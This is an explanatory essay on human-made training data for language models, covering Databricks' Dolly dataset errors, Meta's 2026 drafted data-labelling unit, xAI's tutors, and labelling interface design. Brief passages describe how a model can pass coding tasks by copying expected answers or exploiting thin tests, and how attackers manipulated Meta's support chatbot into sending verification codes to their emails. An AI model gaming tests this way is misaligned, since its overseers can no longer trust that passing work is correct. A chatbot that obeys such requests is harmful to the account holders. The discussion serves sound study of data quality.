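Databricks' dataset card, the page that documents the data, appears in one copy alongside 100 of the records. They vary a lot in quality.

| Prompt | Employee's answer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "If I have more pieces at the time of stalemate, have I won?" (with a passage about chess) | No, because stalemate is a draw and captured pieces make no difference | Correct, and corrects the user's misunderstanding |
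| "Who became king of Holland in 1806?" | "William I of the Netherlands" | Wrong: it was Louis Bonaparte |
| A request to sort "each of the following" into primary and secondary colours, with no list after it | The names of six colours | The list belongs in the prompt, and nobody has sorted it |
| "How can I contribute to Spark?" | Yes, because the project is open source and open to everyone | Answers a different question |

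The last one is surprising because Databricks' founders created Spark, a program for processing large amounts of data.

A model trained on the record about Holland learns one false fact. Training on the colour record could do more general damage, because the model learns to answer an incomplete request with a list when it should ask for the missing items.

Some employees copied text instead of writing their own. The answer to "Who is Thomas Jefferson?", for example, begins by repeating the opening lines of the supplied Wikipedia passage word for word. Demonstrations like this teach a model to copy, as labellers' choices did in OpenAI's early summarisation project.

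Databricks warned in the model's documentation that the data might contain typos and factual errors. After release, it deleted records in which the instruction and answer were identical, and stripped out Wikipedia's bracketed reference marks. Where the same text appeared as both the reference passage and the answer, it removed the passage and moved the record to open question answering. A simple program can find all of these faults by comparing or searching text, but finding a factual error, such as the wrong king, requires a person or system that knows the correct answer.

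He, Garg and Mueller, in *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset*, looked for that second type of error. They work for Cleanlab, which sells software for finding bad data. They used a language model to score how much confidence each answer deserved. The lowest-scoring records included one that names Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil and another that lists huskies and collies as birds. They also found more prompts whose lists had ended up in the answer. They suspected that part of the instruction had been saved in the response, which could easily happen when somebody fills in an online form quickly.

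The tool also made mistakes. It flagged an answer saying that the world celebrates Hindi Diwas on 10 January, which the article corrects to 14 September. But India celebrates Hindi Diwas on 14 September, and World Hindi Day is on 10 January, so the employee's answer was defensible. Another flagged answer credits the aeroplane to Alberto Santos-Dumont, as many Brazilians do, rather than the Wright brothers. A third lists "snack, cockroach, caterpillar" as reptiles. The article corrects "snack" to "snake" but keeps the two insects in the list.

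The article shows the worst examples of errors in the dataset but doesn't estimate how common errors are.

### What the contest rewarded

Databricks most likely scored its leaderboard by counting entries, though its method is unclear. Employees were submitting more than 2,000 a day, far too many for a small team to grade overnight.

If each record earned one point, "Vermeer" earned as much as another employee's four-paragraph guide to building a campfire. The quickest way up the leaderboard would then be to repeat a type of prompt that takes seconds to write. Five of the 100 displayed records look as if they were written this way. They use nearly the same wording to ask which of two instruments is string or percussion, or string or woodwind, or which of two animals is extinct. The answers are correct, but a model learns little from the fifth that it couldn't learn from the first. It is unknown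 whether one person wrote all five, or whether a prize was the reason.

Scoring people by the number of records they write also discourages the hardest work. Conover said good summaries were particularly difficult to collect because they are long and require thought, whereas he could pick out the names in a passage while watching television. The 100 displayed records include 30 open questions, 11 summaries and only 3 pieces of creative writing. These records may not be typical of the full dataset, and people may prefer writing trivia questions, but a contest that counts records gives them no reason to choose harder tasks.

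Conover's team found that models trained on short answers give short answers. Conover valued the campfire guide because a model must be trained on thoughtful, detailed answers before it will write them.

Prizes for the top 20 also give most people little reason to take part, since somebody in 2,000th place in a company of 5,000 has no realistic chance of winning. Conover gave most of the credit to Ghodsi's emails and to employees' enthusiasm. He also thought colleagues behaved better than strangers would have, because they wanted the company to end up with something useful rather than "a performance of usefulness". His explanation may well be right, since every record could have been as thin as "Vermeer" and many were fuller. But goodwill doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as believing that William I became king in 1806.

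The contest got busy employees to write a lot of text in a week, but it gave them no reason to check facts, avoid repeating themselves, or obey the ban on AI-written text. Databricks could have awarded points only for records that a second employee had approved. At two minutes per record, this review would have taken about 500 hours in total. Colleagues would have caught the unsorted colours, though perhaps not every wrong date.

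### How Dolly 2.0 performed

Databricks made Dolly 2.0 by instruction-tuning Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, on only the employees' records. Databricks wrote in its documentation that Dolly 2.0 was "not a state-of-the-art model" but followed instructions surprisingly well, unlike the original Pythia.

Databricks reported that the model struggled with complicated sentences, programming, mathematics, dates, factual accuracy, open-ended questions, lists of a specified length, imitating a style, and humour. It also found that the model lacked some abilities "present in the original model", such as writing a well-formatted letter.

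Dolly 2.0 makes an error in one of the three examples in the announcement. Databricks gave it part of the company's product documentation, about a type of database server that comes in "serverless", "pro" and "classic" versions. According to the documentation, customers who create one through the programming interface have to ask explicitly for the serverless version, but Dolly 2.0 answered that this was true of the pro version. In another example, it correctly identified the battery and the camera as a customer's complaints about a phone.

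On the benchmarks that Databricks published, Dolly 2.0 scored slightly worse than the first Dolly, which had half as many parameters and was trained on the Alpaca dataset. These scores can't be used to compare the quality of the employees' data with Alpaca's, because the two models started from different base models and Alpaca had more than three times as many examples. Databricks didn't publish a test that trained the same model on each dataset.

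Databricks also called Dolly 2.0 the first open-source model of its kind. In *Introducing the first open source, instruction-following LLM*, the user dfurman objected that Google's Flan-T5 models already followed instructions and allowed commercial use. A Databricks employee conceded that the claim was arguable. The narrower claim was that people had written the data specifically to make a model behave like ChatGPT. Conover contrasted this with Google's Flan data, where the answer might be only "positive" or "negative".

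### Cleaning and filtering the records

Databricks allowed anyone to modify the dataset, so other people could correct it. Argilla, a data-labelling software company, made a version called *databricks-dolly-15k-curated-multilingual*. It corrected some records automatically and had people edit about 400 by hand. Argilla asked these editors to check that the instruction, passage and answer made sense together and matched the category, and to make each answer complete but concise. They could discard a record if they were unsure. The records edited by hand are about 2.7% of the dataset, which is better read as a minimum for how many needed work than as an error rate.

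Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, deleted records instead of repairing them. They asked ChatGPT to score the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 and kept those that scored at least 4.5. Of the 15,000 Dolly records, 2,996 (20%) passed. In the AI-written Alpaca data, 9,229 of 52,002 records (18%) had passed the same test. By this measure, the Databricks employees' answers were hardly better than the OpenAI model's answers, which they were meant to replace.

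The researchers then trained models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the filtered Dolly records and compared them with models trained on the full set. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the answers of the models trained on the filtered records. The larger filtered-data model also scored higher on four standard benchmarks than a model trained on all 15,000 records and one trained on 3,000 chosen at random. The comparison with the random sample rules out the possibility that the filtered dataset was better merely because it was smaller. The result is consistent with LIMA, an experiment from the same year that used 1,000 carefully selected examples.

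The cutoff was very strict, so the 80% of employees' answers that failed it were not necessarily bad. When Chen and colleagues lowered it from 4.5 to 4.0 for the Alpaca data, the number of records that passed rose from about 9,000 to 39,000. The filter and the judge were also both OpenAI models, and both may give higher scores to answers that resemble their own. Three people compared answers from models trained on filtered and unfiltered Alpaca data, and they favoured the filtered version by 63 to 33, with 64 ties. For Dolly, the evidence comes from the AI judge and the benchmarks.

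Some users were blunter. In 2025, one started a discussion of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, under the title "Your employees were clearly bored". Hugging Face also hosts a heavily cut version of Dolly. Its creator removed every record that came with a reference passage, judging most of them low quality, which would have eliminated the good answer about stalemate along with the copied one about Jefferson. The creator also had an AI model judge the remaining records, but thought it did so poorly. The creator suggests that anyone training on these records add an instruction that the model is "a bored Databricks, Inc. employee who is forced to answer questions". This is presumably meant to teach the model to give lazy answers only when it has that instruction.

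## Engineers and other employees making training data at Meta and xAI

Databricks collected training data through a voluntary contest that took each employee a few minutes. In 2026, Meta assigned thousands of employees, many of whom had not volunteered, to make training data full-time.

### How Meta filled the unit

Meta created its Applied AI Engineering unit in March 2026 to supply data to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its models. Maher Saba, a vice president from the virtual reality division, led the unit and reported to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. According to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*, Saba's founding memo described a "data engine" with up to 50 employees per manager. One team would build tools. Saba, quoted in eWeek's *Meta Builds New AI ‘Data Engine’ Teams to Train Smarter Models*, said a second would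 carry out tasks, generate data and provide evaluations for the people training the models.

Saba first asked for volunteers. In April he told staff that leaders across Meta had chosen strong software engineers and that "the transfers aren't optional", according to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). He had already said the long-term goal was for AI agents to do most of the work of building, testing and shipping Meta's products while people monitored them.

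More transfers followed in May, when Meta was also preparing to lay off about 8,000 people. Employees called the transfers "the draft". The company said that anyone who joined the unit would be safe from the layoffs, according to *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Most of those selected learned by unexpected email and had to either join the unit or leave the company, according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026).

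### How many people moved

The usual figure for the unit is about 6,500, but published figures range from 2,000 to 7,000:

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | 7,000 | Staff moving to several AI initiatives | Internal memo seen by Reuters |
| 20 May | About 2,000 | Applied AI | Four unnamed employees |
| June | About 6,500 | Applied AI | WIRED, which spoke to three unnamed employees, and a newsletter that gives no source |
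| September | Roughly 7,000 | Applied AI | Fortune, which gives no source |

The memo is the firmest evidence, but it covers more than Applied AI. NDTV's *7,000 Staff To Shift To AI Roles As Meta Cuts Jobs*, which carries the Reuters report, names three other destinations for the staff, including a group that would measure productivity. NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) also gives the total of 7,000, citing an unnamed source, and reports that Meta's spokesperson declined to discuss which teams were growing. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) assigns all 7,000 to Applied AI, apparently confusing the unit with the whole programme.

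The figures of 2,000 and 6,500 could both be right. Some employees were not due to learn of their transfers until 20 May, so the unit may have more than tripled within weeks. But Meta has not confirmed either number.

Gergely Orosz, who writes the software industry newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, estimated in June that 4,000 to 5,000 of the 6,500 were software engineers, which would be 16% to 20% of Meta's roughly 25,000 engineers. He also wrote that core teams lost 30% to 50% of their engineers. That could be true of the worst-hit teams but not of the whole company, and he used 20% to 30% in later articles. He calls the unit Agent Data Optimisation, which may be the name of a group within Applied AI.

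### One coding task from start to finish

Some of the work was simple, such as having a model build a website and recording whether it looked good. Orosz reports that engineers more often invented a problem, wrote tests for it, packaged both, and criticised the code that models wrote in response.

Suppose an engineer asks for a program that finds the fewest rooms needed for a list of meetings. This common interview question is far too easy for current models, but the same faults can occur in a task that takes days.

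The engineer may leave an assumption out of the problem, for example, that a meeting can start at 10:00 in a room where another ends at 10:00. A model's solution that allows time for people to leave will then fail the tests, even though it follows a reasonable reading of the request.

The next step is to write tests, each of which pairs an input with the expected answer. Too few tests can let a wrong program pass. Imagine that a model writes a program that counts how many other meetings overlap with each meeting, takes the highest count and adds one:

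| Meetings | Correct number of rooms | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:00 and 9:30–11:00 | 2 | 2 |
| 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 | 1 | 1 |
| Three meetings at 9:00–10:00 | 3 | 3 |
| 9:00–12:00, 9:00–10:00 and 11:00–12:00 | 2 | 3 |

The program is wrong because two short meetings can both overlap with a long one without overlapping with each other. An engineer who stopped after three tests would miss this error.

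The missing test also affects training. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two are correct, three have this flaw and three crash. With three tests, five attempts pass, so training makes both the flawed method and the correct one more likely. With the fourth test, only the two correct attempts would earn a reward.

The engineer then puts the problem and tests into a Docker container, a package that includes the software a program needs so that it runs the same way on different machines. Meta's engineers used a framework called Harbor for this. If required software is missing, every attempt fails, however good the model's code is. If the engineer leaves the expected answers in a folder the model can open, the model can pass by copying them. A test that depends on the current date may work when the engineer packages it and fail a month later.

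An engineer can get some idea of a task's difficulty by running several models on it, but a few attempts can be misleading. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail four attempts in a row 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so the engineer may conclude that it can't solve the problem.

Broken tasks are a bigger worry, because no model can pass them, so they look like very hard tasks. Suppose engineers write 100 tasks, 10 of them broken, and models fail 9 of the sound ones. A manager who keeps only the tasks that models fail will have 19, more than half of them broken. Asking for harder problems therefore raises the share of bad data unless someone shows that each problem has a solution. The engineer's own solution is a useful check, but it won't reveal an unstated assumption that the engineer also made when writing the tests.

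Finally, the engineer reads the models' code and gives feedback. The engineer could catch the flaw in the room-counting program at this stage, but may not look closely after just seeing it pass every test. Engineers may also mark down code merely because it isn't in their own style, which would be a systematic error if many of them learned the same habits at the same company. Their attention probably also falls as the work becomes repetitive. Orosz wrote that it needs good software engineers but gets repetitive "really quickly".

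### The case for using employees

Zuckerberg told a staff meeting on 30 April that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than "the average set of people that you can get to do tasks", according to leaked remarks quoted by Common Dreams (2026). He expected that if employees built tools and solved problems to teach the models, Meta's models would improve at coding faster than those of rivals without thousands of very strong engineers.

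The State of AI, an industry newsletter, argues that developers need new problems that today's models fail to solve and can't have memorized from the internet, and that fewer people can write such problems as the models improve. It also claims that AI-written training data has reached a quality ceiling for the most advanced models, but it offers no measurements.

The need for difficult new problems is hard to dispute, but it doesn't follow that employees are the best people to write them. Zuckerberg compared his engineers with the average person available for such tasks. Meta didn't have to hire the average person, so the relevant comparison is between an engineer drafted into the work and a good contractor who applied for it. Orosz reports that vendors were offering software developers $100 an hour or more, and marketplaces for professional experts were already supplying other AI companies.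 Meta had also paid more than $14 billion in 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, and had put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work.

Employees have some advantages over contractors. Meta already knows how good its engineers are, and they have experience with large, long-lived software. In-house work is also easier to keep secret. Contractors, however, cost less, can stop when the project ends, and leave no gap in the team that runs Instagram. They also chose the work, which may matter a lot when a task takes hours of concentration and a careless test is hard to spot.

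Meta could have settled this by giving both groups the same brief, training the same model on each set of tasks, and comparing the results and costs, but it has not published such a comparison.

### Recording employees at work

Zuckerberg's remarks also covered a separate programme that reports often confuse with the labelling. From April 2026, Meta's Model Capability Initiative recorded keystrokes and mouse movements on most employees' work computers to teach models how people use software. These employees were doing their ordinary jobs and didn't write, compare or rate anything for a model, so they were not labellers in that role. However, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Saba's unit was to use the recordings to build AI tools.

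More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme. Meta paused the programme in June after private conversations and information about staff performance became accessible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026).

### Morale, resignations and lost expertise

Three employees told WIRED anonymously that people in the unit were unhappy. They called the work "soul-crushing", according to Tangermann in *Meta’s Super Expensive New AI Team Is Already a Complete Catastrophe*. One compared the unit to a gulag and described having no purpose, little contact with anyone and a set of tasks to finish every week. During a video call open to thousands of staff, somebody interrupted to insult one of Meta's AI executives.

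Three people can't represent 6,500, and the unhappiest may be the most likely to contact a journalist. But Orosz heard similar things from his own contacts, most of whom found it hard to stay motivated. Until about 2024, new engineers at Meta usually chose their team after a six-week introduction and could change teams fairly easily afterwards. Being assigned to repetitive work without being asked was a sharp change, and those assigned worried that staying too long would hurt their careers.

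One engineer in the unit told Orosz that the work was motivating and interesting. The engineer varied the technologies in the tasks, looked for harder challenges, and expected to do more ordinary software engineering after the training phase. Varied tasks are probably also better for the model. It is unclear how much freedom other engineers had to choose their tasks.

Some of those drafted left. In his newsletter feature *The Pulse*, Orosz describes a senior engineer who disliked the new job enough to accept a lower-paid offer from Google. Meta countered with a large grant of shares. The engineer showed Google the figure, Google raised its offer, and the engineer left. Orosz spoke to seven senior engineers who had received such counter-offers, worth between $400,000 and more than $1 million over three years. At the bottom of that range, Meta was offering about $133,000 extra a year to keep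 one person. By comparison, a contractor working 2,000 hours a year at $100 an hour would cost $200,000 in total.

It is hard to tell how many people resigned because of the labelling, because the layoffs, the recording programme and the fear of more cuts all came within a few months, and some of the people Orosz interviewed had never worked in the unit. Meta's headcount fell by 3% in the second quarter, to 75,472. Tronco notes that this total still included the roughly 8,000 people affected by the layoffs, so more people must have left for other reasons than joined. But Meta had also closed 6,000 vacancies, so headcount would probably have fallen even with a normal number of resignations.

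Moving engineers to the unit also hurt other teams. Orosz reports that infrastructure and security teams were among the worst affected, and that some lost their best engineers. In a later issue of *The Pulse*, Orosz describes teams whose key engineers took critical knowledge with them when they moved to labelling.

He also links the transfers to a security failure on Instagram at the end of May, when attackers took over accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to send a verification code to an email address they chose. People inside Meta told Orosz that Instagram's trust and safety team had lost about half its staff to labelling and layoffs, and that AI had both written and reviewed the faulty code. A smaller team might well be slower to notice an attack, but Meta had not published its own account of the causes when Orosz wrote, so it is unclear how much the transfers contributed.

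### What management admitted and changed

In a memo on 12 June, Zuckerberg wrote that "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more". Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta made ‘mistakes’ in AI workforce shift* (2026) reports that he promised to look for new roles for people reassigned to train models and to reduce the number of employees per manager. He also said that creating the new jobs had let Meta shrink other teams, knowing it could transfer some people back if it had cut too far. So the unit was partly a reserve of staff, and its size may not reflect how much training data Meta needed.

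He still called the work "critical to advancing our models". Bosworth was blunter about how Meta had handled it. He told staff that morale was among the worst he had seen in 20 years at the company, according to The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*. That article reports that he called the reorganisation itself "atrocious". The State of AI reports a much narrower admission, that Meta had done an "atrocious job" of explaining the unit's purpose to the people it had moved there.

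Later in June, Meta told the drafted staff that it would "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to continue. The State of AI points out that the company still needed difficult problems but might have fewer people to write them. Letting people choose could also improve the data, if those who stayed were the ones who liked the work.

Applied AI was still operating in September. Meta had begun asking some of the unit's engineers whether they would like to manage teams, and Tronco, citing Business Insider's four unnamed sources, says accepting was voluntary. Some of these people had been managers before Meta moved them. A manager with 50 direct reports has little time to read anyone's tests, so smaller teams could make it easier to catch bad tasks, though Meta did not give that as its reason. Meta hasn't disclosed how many people took up the June offer and left the unit.

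### Whether the data improved Meta's models

Orosz wrote in August that Meta had done all this to restart its work on coding models and release Muse Spark, which at the time tied for seventh place in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. He later placed it behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google's.

A ranking can't show how much the engineers' tasks contributed, because Meta had also hired new researchers and was spending far more on computing, and either could have produced the same improvement. Orosz offers no data linking the tasks to the improvement, and Meta has published no comparison of a model trained with and without them. Zuckerberg's prediction of faster progress in coding remains publicly untested for Muse Spark and the models after it. Even a large gain would not show that employees had to write the tasks, because contractors might have written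 equally good ones.

### xAI's tutors

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, hired people specifically to label data in-house and calls them AI tutors. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that the team had about 1,500 members and was the largest at the company. Many were generalists, who labelled all sorts of material, while specialists worked in fields such as coding or medicine.

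That month xAI told tutors to put aside their normal work and take tests that would help determine their roles. The subjects included coding, finance, medicine, safety and Grok's personality, and one test was for "shitposters and doomscrollers", meaning people who spend a lot of time on internet humour and bad news. Soon afterwards the company dismissed at least 500 tutors, about a third of the team, by email. It told them it no longer needed most generalists, and announced that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

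A test of medical knowledge can help a company decide who should check medical answers. It is less useful for finding people who notice a rude tone or a confusing explanation, since generalists may notice these as well as specialists do. xAI did not publish the test results or compare them with the quality of each tutor's previous labels, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept its best labellers.

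Both companies wanted people who could set and judge harder work. Meta reassigned skilled engineers who had not applied to be labellers, kept paying their salaries, and later let them leave the unit. xAI dismissed people it had hired as labellers and looked for others with more specialised skills. Its tutors had little job security even though they worked in-house. The company cut off their access to its systems on the day it dismissed them, though it said it would pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November.

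## Instructions and screen design

A labeller who compares two answers must judge them by the criteria in the instructions and can record only what the screen allows. Changing the instructions or the screen can change the labels, even when the same people read the same answers.

*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes an experiment in which people marked texts as offensive or hateful using five different screen designs. The share they marked offensive ranged from 52% to 59% across the designs, and the share they marked hateful from 27% to 34%. Models trained on those labels differed in accuracy by two or three percentage points. These differences are modest, but the task is simpler than comparing two long answers and leaves less room for interpretation.

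### Wording

Eckman and colleagues, who are survey researchers, recommend treating a labelling task like a questionnaire. The screen should show definitions in full, not behind a link, and use the same scale throughout. The language should suit a 16-year-old, and a few people should try the task before everyone else starts.

They also warn against questions that ask about two things at once. Anthropic's early labellers, for example, had to pick the answer that was more helpful and honest. If one answer is more helpful and the other more honest, each labeller has to decide which matters more, and the researchers never find out what they decided.

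Even careful instructions leave gaps. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that NVIDIA and its vendor had to settle whether a coherent answer must fit the earlier conversation, and how to rate helpfulness when the request is unclear. They measured agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during the project. But the team also discarded outlying labels and removed labellers who often disagreed with others. Both steps raise agreement automatically, so it is unclear how much the clearer instructions helped.

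### Two answers or a ranking of several

A labeller who ranks *K* answers produces many comparisons at once. Each answer can be paired with *K* − 1 others, which gives *K*(*K* − 1) pairs, but this counts every pair twice. The number of comparisons is therefore:

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

A labeller who ranks four answers to one prompt produces six pairwise comparisons. Making six comparisons on different prompts would require reading six prompts and twelve answers.

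The six comparisons contain less information than six separate ones, though. A labeller who ranks A above B and B above C has also placed A above C, so that last comparison adds nothing new. The gap widens quickly as the list grows:

| Answers ranked | Comparisons | Possible results if every comparison were independent | Possible rankings without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
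| 9 | 36 | About 69 billion | 362,880 |

A single ranking mistake can make several comparisons wrong. If a labeller misreads the best of nine answers and ranks it last, eight of the 36 comparisons are wrong, and all eight count against the same answer. Because comparisons from one prompt share answers, developers should keep them together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the reward model is partly tested on answers it was trained on, and its accuracy looks better than it is.

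Meta had labellers compare pairs of answers for *Llama 2* mainly because this let it collect a wider variety of prompts. In an hour, a labeller can cover more subjects by comparing two answers per prompt than by ranking nine.

Sun and colleagues compared answers to different prompts. Reward models trained on these comparisons did better than ones trained on comparisons of answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to a prompt were very similar. However, the labels came from an existing reward model rather than from people, who might struggle to say whether a recipe for soup is better than an explanation of inflation.

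### A choice or a score

Scoring two answers separately lets a labeller record that both are bad, which choosing the better one can't show. But one labeller may give a 4 to an answer that another would give a 3. Many developers prefer comparisons because they expect labellers to agree more often about which answer is better than about how good each one is.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested that expectation on 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, each with a conversation and two possible answers. They recruited 33 people on a graduate computer science course and gave them an hour of training. Two labellers judged each item in both formats at different times. In one format they scored single answers from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better answer or neither, then said how large the difference was. The researchers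 converted the scores into preferences so that they could compare the formats:

| Agreement between two labellers | Separate scores | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference, including no preference | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one labeller had none | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither scores nor choices were clearly more reliable. A labeller's scores and choices implied the same preference only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different people agreed when using the same format. The items that caused serious disagreement also differed between the formats, overlapping by only about a quarter.

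Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scores and choices may measure related but different things. Some of the mismatch could come from labellers changing their minds between sessions. The study could have measured this by having some labellers repeat a format, but each labeller did each format only once. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a project with detailed criteria might get more consistent results.

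### How NVIDIA collected both

NVIDIA's labellers gave scores and preferences for the same pairs of answers. They scored answers on the five scales from the original HelpSteer, but rated two answers per prompt instead of four to reduce mental effort. They rated both answers consecutively so that a much better answer would get a much higher score.

To record preferences, labellers rated one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or said that neither was valid. They could not choose a tie. The company later used the same scale for a larger dataset covering science, code and 13 natural languages besides English.

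| | *HelpSteer2* | *HelpSteer2-Preference* | *HelpSteer3-Preference* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Five scores per answer | Choice, strength and written reason | Choice, strength and written reason |
| Labellers per item | At least 3, with 2 more after a large disagreement (average 3.41) | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Filtering | Kept the three closest labels and dropped about 10% of items that still varied by more than 2 points | Same rule, then dropped the 22% of remaining items that averaged out to a tie | Same rule, and dropped any item that a labeller marked "neither valid" |
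| Final size | 10,681 pairs | 7,118 pairs | 40,476 pairs, including ties left out of training |

Wang and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA and its vendor filtered out about half of all the scores that labellers produced. This filtering makes the published agreement figures hard to interpret. Kappa for the preferences rose from 0.489 before filtering to 0.878 afterwards, but anyone who keeps the three most similar labels and drops the most disputed items will get a high kappa.

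HelpSteer2 produced good reward models. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for which the better answer is already known. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters picked the better answer 88.8% of the time after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 73.9% after training on Anthropic's much larger dataset and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one labeller per answer. More labellers probably helped, but stronger models had also written the new answers, so the labelling may not explain all of the improvement.

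The two formats did about equally well for training. The best model trained only on helpfulness scores reached 93.0% on RewardBench, and the best trained only on preferences reached 92.7%. Training on the scores first and then the preferences gave 93.7%, or 94.1% after a further adjustment to the model. The formats seem to capture slightly different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, labellers consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

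### Overall quality or separate attributes

An overall judgement is quick to make, but it doesn't show how much weight the labeller gave to each quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo measured those weights in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). One group of labellers gave 900 outputs an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same outputs for ten types of error, such as irrelevance, repetition and factual mistakes. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's material lowered it much less.

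Labellers' general impression of an answer can influence how they rate its accuracy, even when the screen has a separate box for accuracy. As a test, researchers sometimes showed labellers an answer that the model had written for a different request. Labellers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although an irrelevant statement can still be true.

The same thing may have happened with HelpSteer2, where the correlation between correctness and helpfulness scores was 0.94. NVIDIA's labellers may have cared much more about facts than Hosking's did, as their guidelines encouraged, or they may have decided that an answer was good and then given it high marks for both. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so the labellers could judge some attributes separately.

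Confident wording makes factual errors harder to spot. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or as if unsure of the subject. The researchers then compared the labellers' error reports with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. Labellers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They also thought hesitant answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, partly because hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

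Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since a good answer can justifiably sound confident. The researchers were also checking their own hypothesis, so independent experts would have been more convincing. Still, the result suggests asking "Is this accurate?" isn't enough if labellers answer by judging the tone.

### Ties and preference strength

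NVIDIA left out ties because it wanted labellers to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. But a labeller who sees no difference has to pick one anyway, so the training data then contains a preference the labeller didn't have.

Meta's Llama 2 labellers also had to choose, but they could mark their choice as "negligibly better/unsure". The other levels were "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better". Meta used these levels to set the margin in the reward model's loss:

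$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

Here *m* is the margin. For the two answers about the blue sky, the loss without a margin was 0.20 when the labeller picked the better one. If the labeller called the chosen answer significantly better, Meta's smaller version of the margin would raise the loss to 0.47 and its larger version to 1.70. Training would keep pushing the scores apart, even though they were already in the right order.

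The table gives both versions of the margin and how often Meta's final reward models agreed with labellers on comparisons held back from training. Each results column covers the reward model built for that purpose.

| Labeller's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Helpfulness accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 67.5% | 76.3% |
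| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | – | – | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The reward models predicted the weakest preferences only slightly better than chance. Labellers had said they could barely choose between the answers in these cases, so the low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the models were flawed. These weak preferences also became more common as Llama 2 improved and the two answers became harder to tell apart.

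The margin itself made little difference to overall accuracy. In a separate test on helpfulness, accuracy was 62.5% without it, 63.0% with the small version and 62.9% with the large one. The large margin helped most on clear preferences, where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7%. It also pushed reward scores towards the extremes, which Meta warned could affect reinforcement learning.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* describes a simpler way to use preference strength. NVIDIA multiplied the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" label counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. The method did not require a particular gap between the scores. Reward models trained from scratch this way reached 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for both the ordinary loss and Meta's method.

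Different groups of labellers may use the same preference-strength scale differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, labellers managed by Scale AI mostly rated one answer "better", while labels from Translated's workers clustered around no difference. The vendors may have trained their workers to be more or less decisive, but Translated's workers also labelled different prompts, which may have been easier. If training caused the difference, "better" does not mean the same thing from both vendors, and a loss that depends on preference strength will give extra weight to the more decisive vendor's labels.

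Another option is to let labellers accept or reject each answer independently. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to do this for 107 prompts on locally contested subjects. Three people judged the three answers to each prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers won majority approval. The researchers argue that picking a single winner hides answers that people consider valid.

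That percentage doesn't show that participants agreed on which answers were valid. They accepted 65% of the answers, and if they had accepted them at random at that rate, about 81% of prompts would still have had at least two approved answers. But on average they accepted nearly two of the three answers to each prompt, which they couldn't have recorded in a forced choice.

### Written reasons

NVIDIA's labellers justified each preference in one or two sentences, with a required length of 10 to 50 words for HelpSteer3. If each explanation averaged 30 words and each item had three labellers, the final dataset would contain about 3.6 million words of explanation.

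These explanations help reviewers check labellers' work. If a labeller prefers an answer "because it gives the correct dose", a reviewer can look up the dose. In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that reasons also help researchers understand why people disagree, and recommend rewarding labellers for giving good ones. They do not show experimentally that this change in practice improves models.

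NVIDIA tried training on the reasons labellers gave for their choices. A model that learned to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for one that learned only which answer won. The training set was small and the reasons were in free form, so more structured explanations might work better.

### The order of answers and tasks

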